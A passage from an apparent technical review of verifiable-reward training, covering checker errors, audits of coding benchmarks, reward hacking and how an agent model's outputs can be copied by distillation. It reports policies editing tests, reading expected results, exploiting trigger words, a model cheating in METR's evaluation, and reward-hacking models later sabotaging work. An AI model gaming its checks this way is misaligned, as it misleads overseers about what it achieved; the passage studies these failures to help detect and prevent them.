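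Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. In some runs they inverted all the test results in a randomly chosen 20% of groups. The final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run, although the confidence interval allows a loss of 2.9 points. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% and above performance dropped substantially. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. At 20%, the reversed updates partly cancel the others, leaving on average 60% of the clean update.

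When 10% of the results were instead inverted for single rollouts or single tests, the best score fell by 3 to 5 points, though each setting had only one or two runs. Isolated errors probably did more harm because GRPO gives a lone pass or fail in a group so much weight.

Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when rewards were inverted for 30% of the questions.

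### Errors that redirect learning

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic checker errors, which depend on what the model writes. Their tasks were sums with known answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an error-free checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then added one kind of error at a time.

When the checker wrongly failed correct answers, it mostly just delayed learning, even in an extreme case where it failed every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at the sums.

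False passes did more damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. The answers within each group then received the same reward, so accuracy stopped improving. In other runs, the checker passed any output that contained a certain word. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote text that looked like code, followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the clean checker.

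Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how good the outputs containing the trigger were before training. If they were better than average, rewarding them causes a plateau. If they were worse than average, rewarding them causes a collapse when they are common, but when they are rare they tend to disappear because correct outputs earn more reward overall.

The initial false-pass rate poorly predicts how good the trained policy will be. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted by allowing them on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-pass rate but produced a worse policy, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

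Policies can also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report a training run in which the judge model was easily swayed by phrases that introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

But not every weak test leads to this. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained policies on the incomplete tests that came with a set of Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. The false passes didn't grow over 800 steps. However, Zhang found that close to half of the wrongly given reward went to code with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that could have been identified before training, a pattern not visible in the average.

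Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. They found no training studies on checkers for agents, so it is uncertain how closely state-checked rewards follow the same pattern.

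### What corrections recover

A developer who knows both error rates can correct the reward if the errors are random. Cai and colleagues replace each observed reward R with (R − f) / (1 − n − f), where f is the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. In the example above, a pass becomes 1.06 and a fail −0.12. Correct rollouts then average 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so the developer must apply the correction after that step.

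The false-pass rate is hard to measure, so Cai and colleagues also offer a method that needs only n, the rate at which the checker fails correct answers. It multiplies the update for a passing rollout by n and the update for a failing one by n − 1, which are 0.05 and −0.95 in this example. The average weight is 0 for correct rollouts and −0.85 for wrong ones, so the policy improves by moving away from wrong answers. To estimate n during training, they send a random sample of the failed answers to a small judge model and count how many verdicts it reverses.

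Gupta and Joshi report that this second method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false fails depended on the answer's format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with the natural errors of a rule-based checker. The method failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes. Nobody has tested either correction against false passes that a policy can exploit.

For those, better evidence about the work helps more than algebra. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step, training that had plateaued was only delayed. They needed the perfect checker at every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

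### How often published checkers are wrong

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one implementation. For example, one test file imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned, so correct solutions that didn't use that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't specify.

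These figures don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found difficult. The flawed problems make up at least 16% of all 500. Three experts had already reviewed each problem in the clean-up that produced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could recall some of the original fixes or task texts. This makes overly strict tests a bigger problem, because a model that remembers the expected function name can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail.

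OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 27.4% of the 731 tasks as broken, while software engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The best model had by then passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones.

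Most of these flaws are false fails. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for false passes. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug, and each patch was run alongside the original fix to compare their behaviour. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, 57.8% did. The false-pass rate therefore depends on the attacker, and a policy becomes a stronger attacker as it trains. Some of the differences may be harmless, however. With Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of the tasks showed a difference on a case that the bug report described.

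Such patches also get into training data. Rajan examined 873 agent rollouts that had passed their tests and that developers then used to train a coding model. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and two other reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels.

Checkers that compare answers usually err by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are correct, but that these checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent answers.

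### Can a policy hack a verifiable reward?

A policy that acts in an environment can hack its reward in ways that a text answer doesn't allow. It may edit the tests its work has to pass. It may change the scoring program or read the expected result. Or it may meet the checker's condition without doing what was intended, for example by deleting overdue invoices when the task was to leave none outstanding. Isolating the checker prevents all of these except the last, where the checker works as written but its condition is wrong.

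Introductions to the subject often claim that verifiable rewards can't be hacked, which is partly true. A polite or confident tone doesn't affect a comparison of two numbers, and rule-based mathematics checkers make few false passes. Gupta and Joshi cite two sources that make claims of this kind. One is a survey arguing that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker, and the other is a paper that calls exact answer matching unhackable.

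But the condition a checker tests may differ from the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to find a general rule, while the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. Trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Similarly, a proof checker can establish that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

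Gupta and Joshi report that, across 13 frontier models, agents exploited a program-based grader in 0% to 22.3% of tool-use tasks. Hardening these environments cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its environments were audited before training but still needed 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some environments had left the solution where the agent could find it. The paper also cites earlier research in which models that had learned to hack coding rewards later misbehaved elsewhere, including by sabotaging work.

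The claim holds only if the condition fully matches the task and the policy can't access the checker. Verifiable rewards are generally harder to hack than rewards based on opinions, and their remaining weaknesses are specific enough to look for.

A measurement from June 2026 shows how much hacking can affect a result. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

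If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. If it counts them as successes, the figure exceeds 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left. METR considers none of these numbers robust. In training, a checker that misses the cheating also counts these attempts as successes, and the policy learns from them.

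### A test procedure

The easiest test is to run the checker on an environment where the agent has done nothing. The reward should be 0 unless doing nothing is the right answer. This catches success conditions that are already true in the starting state, and environments that still contain the previous rollout's work. SWE-bench includes a version of this test by requiring some of each task's tests to fail on the unmodified code. Testing with an inactive agent can't detect false passes that require the agent to act.

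Running the checker on solutions known to be correct reveals false fails, but one solution per task isn't enough. In SWE-bench, the original developer's fix passed the tests, yet many of those tests were written specifically for that fix, so they rejected other correct ones. The tester needs several correct solutions that use different approaches, preferably written by people who haven't seen the checker. Even then, an unusual correct solution may fail.

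Running the checker on solutions known to be bad reveals false passes. Useful ones include near-misses from real rollouts, correct work with an unwanted side effect, and the output of a strong model asked to find weaknesses. The tester must confirm that each solution is bad. When Rajan didn't show his attacker the original fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" turned out to be that fix. A checker with a false-pass rate of 10% has a 35% chance of rejecting all 10 solutions in a set of 10 bad ones, and a 4% chance of rejecting all 30 in a set of 30. Ruling out a false-pass rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 bad solutions, and the result covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to include.

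After repairing a checker, the tester should run every solution again. The original fix failed 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote for Rajan, so those tests would have replaced false passes with false fails. Running the code is the best way to catch this, and it can be cheap. The model calls for Rajan's checks on SWE-bench cost $14.36.

Once training starts, people should read a random sample of the rewarded rollouts, plus extra ones from hard tasks, where false passes make up the largest share of rewards. They should compare each rollout's final state and action log with the task rather than rely on the agent's own summary. Reading can turn up hacks that nobody imagined, but it easily misses rare ones. If 1% of rewarded rollouts contain a hack, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. People should also read some failed rollouts, because checkers can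 reject correct answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

A developer should also keep a second check whose results never enter the reward, which might use different tests or a slower and more thorough comparison of states. If the training reward rises while the second check's score stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the first checker. The second check misses any error it shares with the first, so different people should write it from the task description. It also becomes less useful if the developer keeps using its score to choose model versions, because those choices favor versions that benefit from its errors. The developer should examine the results for each task, because Zhang's averages looked harmless while individual tasks rewarded real bugs.

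Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing the checker directly. Gupta and Joshi report that even random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen the problems. The gains largely disappeared on a newer competition, and other model families improved little or got worse.

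Finally, the training software should raise an alarm when the reward jumps, especially on a single task or together with a change in the length or form of the outputs. A policy that finds an easy trigger can start using it in almost all its rollouts within a few dozen steps, as happened in the experiments on sums. A policy may also learn a real skill quickly, so someone has to read the rollouts from just before and after the jump to tell whether it is a hack. This alarm will miss slow changes. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

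## What a copy of the outputs contains and what it leaves out

When a reward depends on checking the environment's end state, someone who copies an agent's outputs can work out the reward only if the copied text reveals enough of that state. The text usually includes what the tools returned, along with the agent's messages and tool calls.

### One transcript, two rewards

A user asks a calendar agent to move Thursday's design review to Friday at 10. The agent calls a tool that moves the event, gets "ok" back, and reports that it has moved the review. The checker requires the event to be at the new time and no attendee to have two meetings at once. The rollout earns 1 if everyone was free on Friday at 10 and 0 if one attendee already had an appointment then. The tool returns "ok" in both cases, so the two transcripts are identical.

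The end state s_T follows from the starting state s_0 and the agent's actions, and the reward is g(s_T). The copier has the actions but not s_0. From the transcript alone, the best possible estimate of the reward is an average:

E[ R | transcript ] = average of g(s_T) over the starting states that fit the transcript

If 20% of the calendars that fit a transcript contain a clash, the average reward for that transcript is 0.8. A copier who marks every such transcript as a pass is wrong one time in five, and collecting more transcripts of the same kind doesn't reduce that error.

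The argument weakens when the agent reads more of the state. If it had looked up the attendees' calendars before moving the review, the transcript would list their appointments, and anyone who knew the rule against clashes could compute the reward. The same is true of a refund agent that lists an order's refunds before and after it acts. Careful agents therefore reveal more, and a state check may well train agents to be careful. A copier is unable to compute the reward only when two starting states are consistent with the same transcript but earn different scores, or when the copier doesn't know what the checker tests.

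### Missing scores and missing failures

Transcripts from a deployed model lack the scores that GRPO learns from, and they show few of the failures the model made earlier in training. Suppose the model double-booked attendees in 10% of its runs early in training and now does so in 0.1%. A thousand transcripts from the deployed model would contain about one double booking, and it would not be labeled as a mistake.

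In principle, a trained model's probabilities can still reveal its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. They then offer a way round this for problems with entropy regularisation, where training also favours policies that keep some randomness. A related standard result applies to language models. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. The best possible policy is then

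π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing π by π₀ and taking the logarithm gives R(x, y) / β, up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt.

To recover the reward this way, a copier needs the starting model, the probabilities under both models, and a training run that reached its optimum. Samples are a poor substitute for the probabilities because successful training leaves almost no failing responses to count. With β = 0.1, a pass multiplies a response's probability by e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to a fail, so the copier would struggle to measure how rare failing responses have become.

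### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that it is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward. They suggest choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. The result is usable, but it may not be the reward function that produced the behaviour.

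Suppose a state checker tests ten conditions and the finished agent meets all ten in every transcript. A checker that tested any subset of them would also have passed every transcript, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible checkers, including one that tests nothing. The copier can't tell which conditions the checker enforced and which the agent would have met anyway. If someone trains a new policy on a guessed checker that omits the rule against changing other records, the policy can earn full marks while damaging those records.

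*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to more kinds of planning and to arbitrary tasks with random outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that anyone who infers a reward must first assume how the reward led to the behaviour. That assumption is shaky for a deployed language model, because its behaviour also comes from its original training text, example answers and often preference rewards. A reward that explained all of its behaviour would therefore have to explain traits such as politeness as well.

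None of this prevents anyone from copying the behaviour itself. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their method may never recover the expert's reward and still produces a policy that performs close to the expert, as measured by that unknown reward. A short inequality in Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explains how this can be. For any reward between 0 and 1,

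expected reward of student ≥ expected reward of teacher − D

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here over complete rollouts. If D is 0.05 and the teacher passes 90% of the time, the student passes at least 85% of the time. The student's training never uses the reward, and the guarantee holds for all rewards at once. Hiding the reward therefore protects the ability only if something else keeps the student from getting close to the teacher.

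### Verdicts, answer keys and environments

A copier may also want a reward so that the student model can learn from its own attempts. How hard it is to get one depends on where the original reward came from.

A judge model's verdict is a model output, so a copier can buy verdicts one query at a time, as rival developers have reportedly done with Claude. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) describes a method that needs only one token per verdict. The judge reads the student model's full reasoning and can answer only "Yes" or "No". In the simplest setting, the reward is p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), so probabilities of 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" give a reward of 0.89. Scores below a threshold are set to 0.

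Before training, this signal's match to the verified reward on school word problems scored 88.0 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 82.0 with a Llama judge of the same size, on a scale where the verified reward itself scores 100. With a strong judge, students trained on these rewards alone did about as well as students trained on answer keys, and better once there were many more problems without answers. The evidence covers only mathematics. A copier who sees only a judge's text loses the graded probabilities, but can ask the judge the same question several times and count the answers.

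Someone without the answer key can approximate it by asking the teacher model the questions, but the copy will include the teacher's mistakes. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer can remove some of these mistakes when the teacher's answers vary. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on a question and its attempts are independent, the majority answer from five attempts is right 84% of the time. Repetition doesn't help on questions where the teacher usually gives the same wrong answer.

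A wrong entry in a copied answer key does limited damage. If the student never gives the teacher's wrong answer, every rollout for that question fails, and the student learns nothing from it under GRPO. The student learns the mistake only if it already makes it sometimes, which is more likely when student and teacher come from the same family of models. Shen, Tu and Wang's results also suggest that copied keys are usable, since training on model-made answers worked about as well as training on their judge's rewards.

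A copier can't get a state check from the teacher in the same way, because the check can run only after the student's actions have changed an environment. The copier could show the teacher a transcript of the student's run and ask whether it succeeded, but the teacher would only be judging the text. In the calendar example, the teacher would have no more access to the other appointment than the copier has. A state check needs a starting state, working tools, and a program that tests the result.

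### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Without a reward, the copier has to rely on imitation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a policy to predict an expert's actions, which is called behaviour cloning. Its main weakness is that the training data contain only situations the teacher got into. If the student deletes the design review instead of moving it, no transcript shows how to restore the event, because the teacher never deleted one, and the student has to guess its next step.

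Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. If the student makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the teacher encounters, then over T steps it can make up to about T²ε mistakes on average. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that may go wrong afterwards. At an error rate of 1% per step:

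| Steps | Runs without any error | Average bad steps if the student always recovers at once | Average bad steps if it never recovers | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 2 | 114 | 400 |

The 60.5% for 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, which assumes that errors at different steps are independent. The other 39.5% of runs contain at least one error, and whether they fail depends on the environment. A student model that searches for the wrong customer can search again, but one that sends a payment twice may have no way to get the money back.

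A bound that grows with the square of the length is too pessimistic for most state-checked tasks. It applies when reward accrues at every step, so a student that leaves the path keeps losing reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the bound as a loss of about R × T × ε, where R is the maximum total reward for a rollout, T is the number of steps, and ε is the student's error rate per step. A state check gives a reward of at most 1, at the end, so with a 1% error rate the loss over 50 steps is at most about 0.5, and this bound grows in proportion to the length.

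### When the penalty for length disappears

Both versions of the bound take the error per step as given and then multiply it by the length of the run. With the log loss, the usual loss for language models, the losses of all the steps add up to the loss of the run, so fine-tuning fits the probability of entire runs. Foster and colleagues therefore ask how likely the student is to depart from the teacher anywhere in a run, instead of starting from the error per step.

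For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss in expected reward ≤ 8R × log(2N / δ) / n

where n is the number of transcripts and N is the number of policies the student could have ended up with. The length doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, a reward of at most 1 and δ = 5%, about 1,400 transcripts keep the loss to 0.1, whether a run takes ten steps or ten thousand. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings, but similar results hold with other measures of a model's complexity.

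In this analysis, a given number of transcripts limits the student's total chance of leaving the teacher's path, however long the transcripts are. A 40% chance over 50 steps is about 1% per step, while a 40% chance over 200 steps is about 0.26% per step. The example of a fixed 1% error therefore holds only if longer transcripts teach the student nothing extra about each step.

The result depends on three conditions. The total reward must stay bounded as runs get longer, which a pass/fail check guarantees. The student must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. It must also be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly, which is the condition most likely to fail.

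Language models choose their tokens at random, which slows learning from their outputs. With a random teacher, the main part of the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of transcripts, so halving it takes four times as many transcripts, compared with twice as many for a teacher that isn't random. This part of the loss doesn't depend on transcript length if the total reward is bounded. It is smaller when the teacher's reward varies less, so by this measure a reliable teacher is easier to copy. For a pass/fail reward, the variance is at most p(1 − p), where p is the teacher's pass rate. That is 0.25 for a teacher that passes half the time and 0.0475 for one that passes 95% of the time.

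Foster and colleagues tested the theory on students with the same network design as their teachers. Students that learned to make a simulated figure walk or to play the Atari game Beamrider copied their teachers about as well over long runs as over short ones. In a language task that involved closing open brackets in the right order, students copied less well as the sequences grew longer. Longer sequences needed a more complex policy, whereas walking further takes the same skill as walking a short way. Long office or programming tasks are probably more like the bracket task, because the agent has more to keep track of as the work goes on.

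A copier who trains a small model on the outputs of a large one also can't realistically expect it to match its teacher exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied students that can't represent their teacher, and they name this kind of distillation as an example. They construct cases where the best possible student is at a squared distance of ε² from the teacher, but ordinary next-token training produces one at a squared distance of order ε² × T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of tokens in the output. If ε² is 0.001, the squared distance for a 500-token output could reach around 0.5, ignoring constants.

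They also prove that no training method that sums a loss over tokens can avoid this growth in general. Another estimator avoids it but is impractical to compute, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better in the simplified models they study. These are worst-case results, and a student may do much better on real tasks. Still, the penalty for length that Foster and colleagues removed can return when the student is weaker than the teacher.

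### Asking the teacher about the student's own attempts

If copying fails because the transcripts lack the student's mistakes, the copier can let the student make them and ask the teacher what to do next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced this method, called DAgger, and tested it on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. The student acts, the teacher gives the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on all the examples collected so far. When a single mistake adds little loss because the teacher could recover from it, the upper bound on the student's total loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, even if every step earns a reward.

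Foster and colleagues show that letting a student ask the teacher for advice can help even in a task with two steps. In their example, the teacher's first move follows a pattern too complicated to learn from a few transcripts, but the second move can repair any first move and is easy to learn. A student that can ask for advice only has to learn the repair, instead of mastering the first move as it would have to with transcripts alone.

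On-policy distillation applies the idea to language models. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, describe the usual form. For each token of the student's response, the developer computes

A = log( teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token )

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, A is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, A is −2.30 and training makes the token less likely.

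The method needs the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens. A company that trains a small model from its own large one can meet both requirements, but a customer who receives only text doesn't have the probabilities.

Xu and colleagues prove that, even with full access, moving the student's next choice slightly towards the teacher's can lower the expected reward. The initial change in reward equals the covariance, under the student's probabilities, between A and the reward the student would go on to earn after each choice. This covariance is negative if the teacher favours choices that the student can't complete successfully. For instance, the teacher may prefer an elegant substitution in an integral when the student could reach the answer only by a longer method.

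*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the student makes a single choice among three actions and the teacher is clearly better. The numbers below illustrate the argument. The third column shows the student moved a tenth of the way to the teacher by Xu and colleagues' formula. The fourth shows the student's probabilities mixed with the teacher's in a ratio of nine to one.

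| Action and its reward | Student | A tenth of the way, by log-probabilities | A tenth of the way, by mixing | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 15% | 60% |
| Mediocre, 0.5 | 60% | 48.2% | 54.1% | 1% |
| Bad, 0 | 30% | 37.3% | 30.9% | 39% |
| Expected reward | 0.400 | 0.386 | 0.421 | 0.605 |

The teacher almost never chooses the mediocre action, so that action's log-ratio is strongly negative and the update quickly takes probability away from it. Much of that probability goes to the bad action. A student that fully matched the teacher would reach the teacher's 0.605, but one that stops early or can't represent the teacher may stay below where it began.

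Xu and colleagues correct this by giving more weight to guidance that agrees with the verified outcome of the whole response. Chen and colleagues' method can reverse the teacher's guidance on a token when following it would lower the reward. Both methods improved on standard on-policy distillation, but they need the checker, which someone copying from outputs doesn't have.

Agrawal and colleagues offer a correction that doesn't need the checker. Their student learns from actions sampled from the teacher in situations the student reached. In the three-action case, a small idealised step of this kind has the effect shown in the mixing column, so the student's average reward rises whenever the teacher's is higher. They prove a similar guarantee for longer responses under some assumptions.

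Their method works with a teacher that returns only text, so it is the more relevant one for copying. A copier with live access to the teacher can present the student's half-finished run as the conversation so far and ask the teacher to continue it. Stored transcripts don't contain these continuations, but collecting them takes many queries.

### Building a replacement

A developer who sells access to an agent model often doesn't control the environment. Customers connect the model to their own tools and databases, and a copier can do the same with tools and databases made up for an invented company. The copier then has the starting state, every tool result and the end state, and can write a checker for them. With the checker, the copier can keep only the teacher's successful runs for fine-tuning, or train the student directly with RLVR.

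Building such environments has become cheaper, as *Agent World Model* showed with its generated databases. Lambert lists synthetic agent data among the ingredients of two large open models from 2025, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Foster and colleagues point to earlier theoretical results in which a student's performance falls less as tasks get longer if it can practise in the environment, even without further help from the expert.

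Copied transcripts are more valuable when the copier also has a checker. If a student passes a task once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of 8 attempts contain a pass, so RLVR gives it almost nothing to learn from. If fine-tuning on the teacher's transcripts raises the pass rate to 20%, about 83% of groups contain both passes and fails. The student can then learn from its own attempts and could in principle overtake the teacher.

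The copier can also prompt the teacher to write a checker. The teacher has no copy of the original, because training gave it only scores, but it can infer what a calendar or refund check should test. It will probably include the obvious conditions and miss arbitrary ones, such as a company rule against reviews before 9:30. These checkers also need testing, as the faulty repair tests in Rajan's audit showed.

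### What stays out of reach

How much a copier lacks depends on its access:

| Access | What the copier can do | What the copier still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored transcripts | Fine-tune on them and use the teacher's answers as a key | Scores, hidden parts of the state, and advice on the student's own mistakes |
| Live access to text | Also buy verdicts and ask the teacher to continue the student's runs | Token probabilities and a real state check |
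| Token probabilities | Also use standard on-policy distillation, if the models share a vocabulary | A real state check |
| Its own environment and checker | Also filter runs by their end state and train with RLVR | The developer's own tasks, records and test conditions |

A copier who has only transcripts can't score a new attempt whose success depends on records the transcripts don't show, and can't recover conditions that the teacher's behaviour never reveals. This protects the developer's checker and the data it runs on, but not the behaviour in the transcripts, and it doesn't stop anyone from building another checker for the same kind of task. For common software such as calendars and shops, a replacement may be good enough. The protection is most valuable where the environment is hard to reproduce, for example because it contains years of a company's private records or rules that nobody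 outside the company knows.

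## Measuring how much of the trained ability can be copied

Only experiments can show how much of a teacher's ability a student gets from transcripts, and the published results conflict. In one well-known comparison, a student that copied a strong teacher easily beat one trained with RLVR. In later experiments, mostly with smaller models, the students trained with RLVR almost always did better than those that copied a teacher.

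### What a fair test compares

A student's score after copying is hard to interpret by itself, because the student could already solve some of the problems before. A better measure is how much of the gap to the teacher it has closed:

copied share = (score after copying − score before) / (teacher's score − score before)

If a student's score rises from 40% to 70% after training on the outputs of a teacher that scores 80%, the student has closed 30 points of the initial 40-point gap, so its copied share is 75%.

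The test needs four versions of the same student: the original, one trained with RLVR alone, one fine-tuned on the teacher's text, and one fine-tuned and then trained with RLVR. A serious rival with a checker would probably build the last version, since it would have no reason to stop after fine-tuning. The version trained with RLVR alone shows how much the student improves without any copied text.

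All versions should train on the same questions. Matching their compute is harder, because fine-tuning on one teacher answer per question is a single pass over fixed text, while in RLVR the student may write 8 or 16 answers to each question. But the copier also benefits from all the compute that went into the teacher and pays only for the queries.

The test should report pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, and also pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a question with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The two measures can rank students differently, as in this invented test with one easy and one hard question:

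| Student | Easy question | Hard question | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 30% | 98% |

Student A is more accurate, but Student B has more to gain from further RLVR. On the hard question, 57% of B's groups of 8 contain both passes and failures, while none of A's do.

Some of the test tasks should also follow different rules from the training tasks, because a student that has only learned the teacher's style may look competent on familiar tasks.

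### A distilled student beats RLVR

DeepSeek's R1-Zero had learned to reason through RLVR alone, without copied reasoning. Guo and colleagues then tested whether the same approach works for a smaller model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, with RLVR for more than 10,000 steps on questions in mathematics, programming and science. They fine-tuned another copy on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and gave it no reinforcement learning. The accuracies were:

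| Test | RLVR alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so the distilled student came within about 7 points of a teacher with 671 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues concluded that a small model gains more from distillation than from reinforcement learning, and with far less compute. They added that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

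The comparison was uneven because the two students trained on different questions. It also didn't include a student trained with both methods, although Guo and colleagues expected RLVR to improve the distilled models further.

### Changed rules and hard questions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rules they hadn't trained on. In one task, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed instructions through city streets, using compass directions in training and left and right in the test.

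All the trained models started from the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model, after a short round of fine-tuning on the answer format. In the text versions of the two tasks, RLVR raised accuracy under the new rules from 11.5% to 15.0% on the card task, and per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8% on the street task. Further fine-tuning instead of RLVR lowered accuracy to 3.4% on the card task and 1.3% per step on the street task.

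The fine-tuned navigator probably failed so badly because it kept naming compass directions under the new rules, a problem that a test with the old rules would not have revealed. But it was trained on fixed correct solutions to a narrow task, whereas a copier would train on varied reasoning from a strong teacher. So the experiment shows a danger of imitation but doesn't measure how much it would hurt a typical copier's results.

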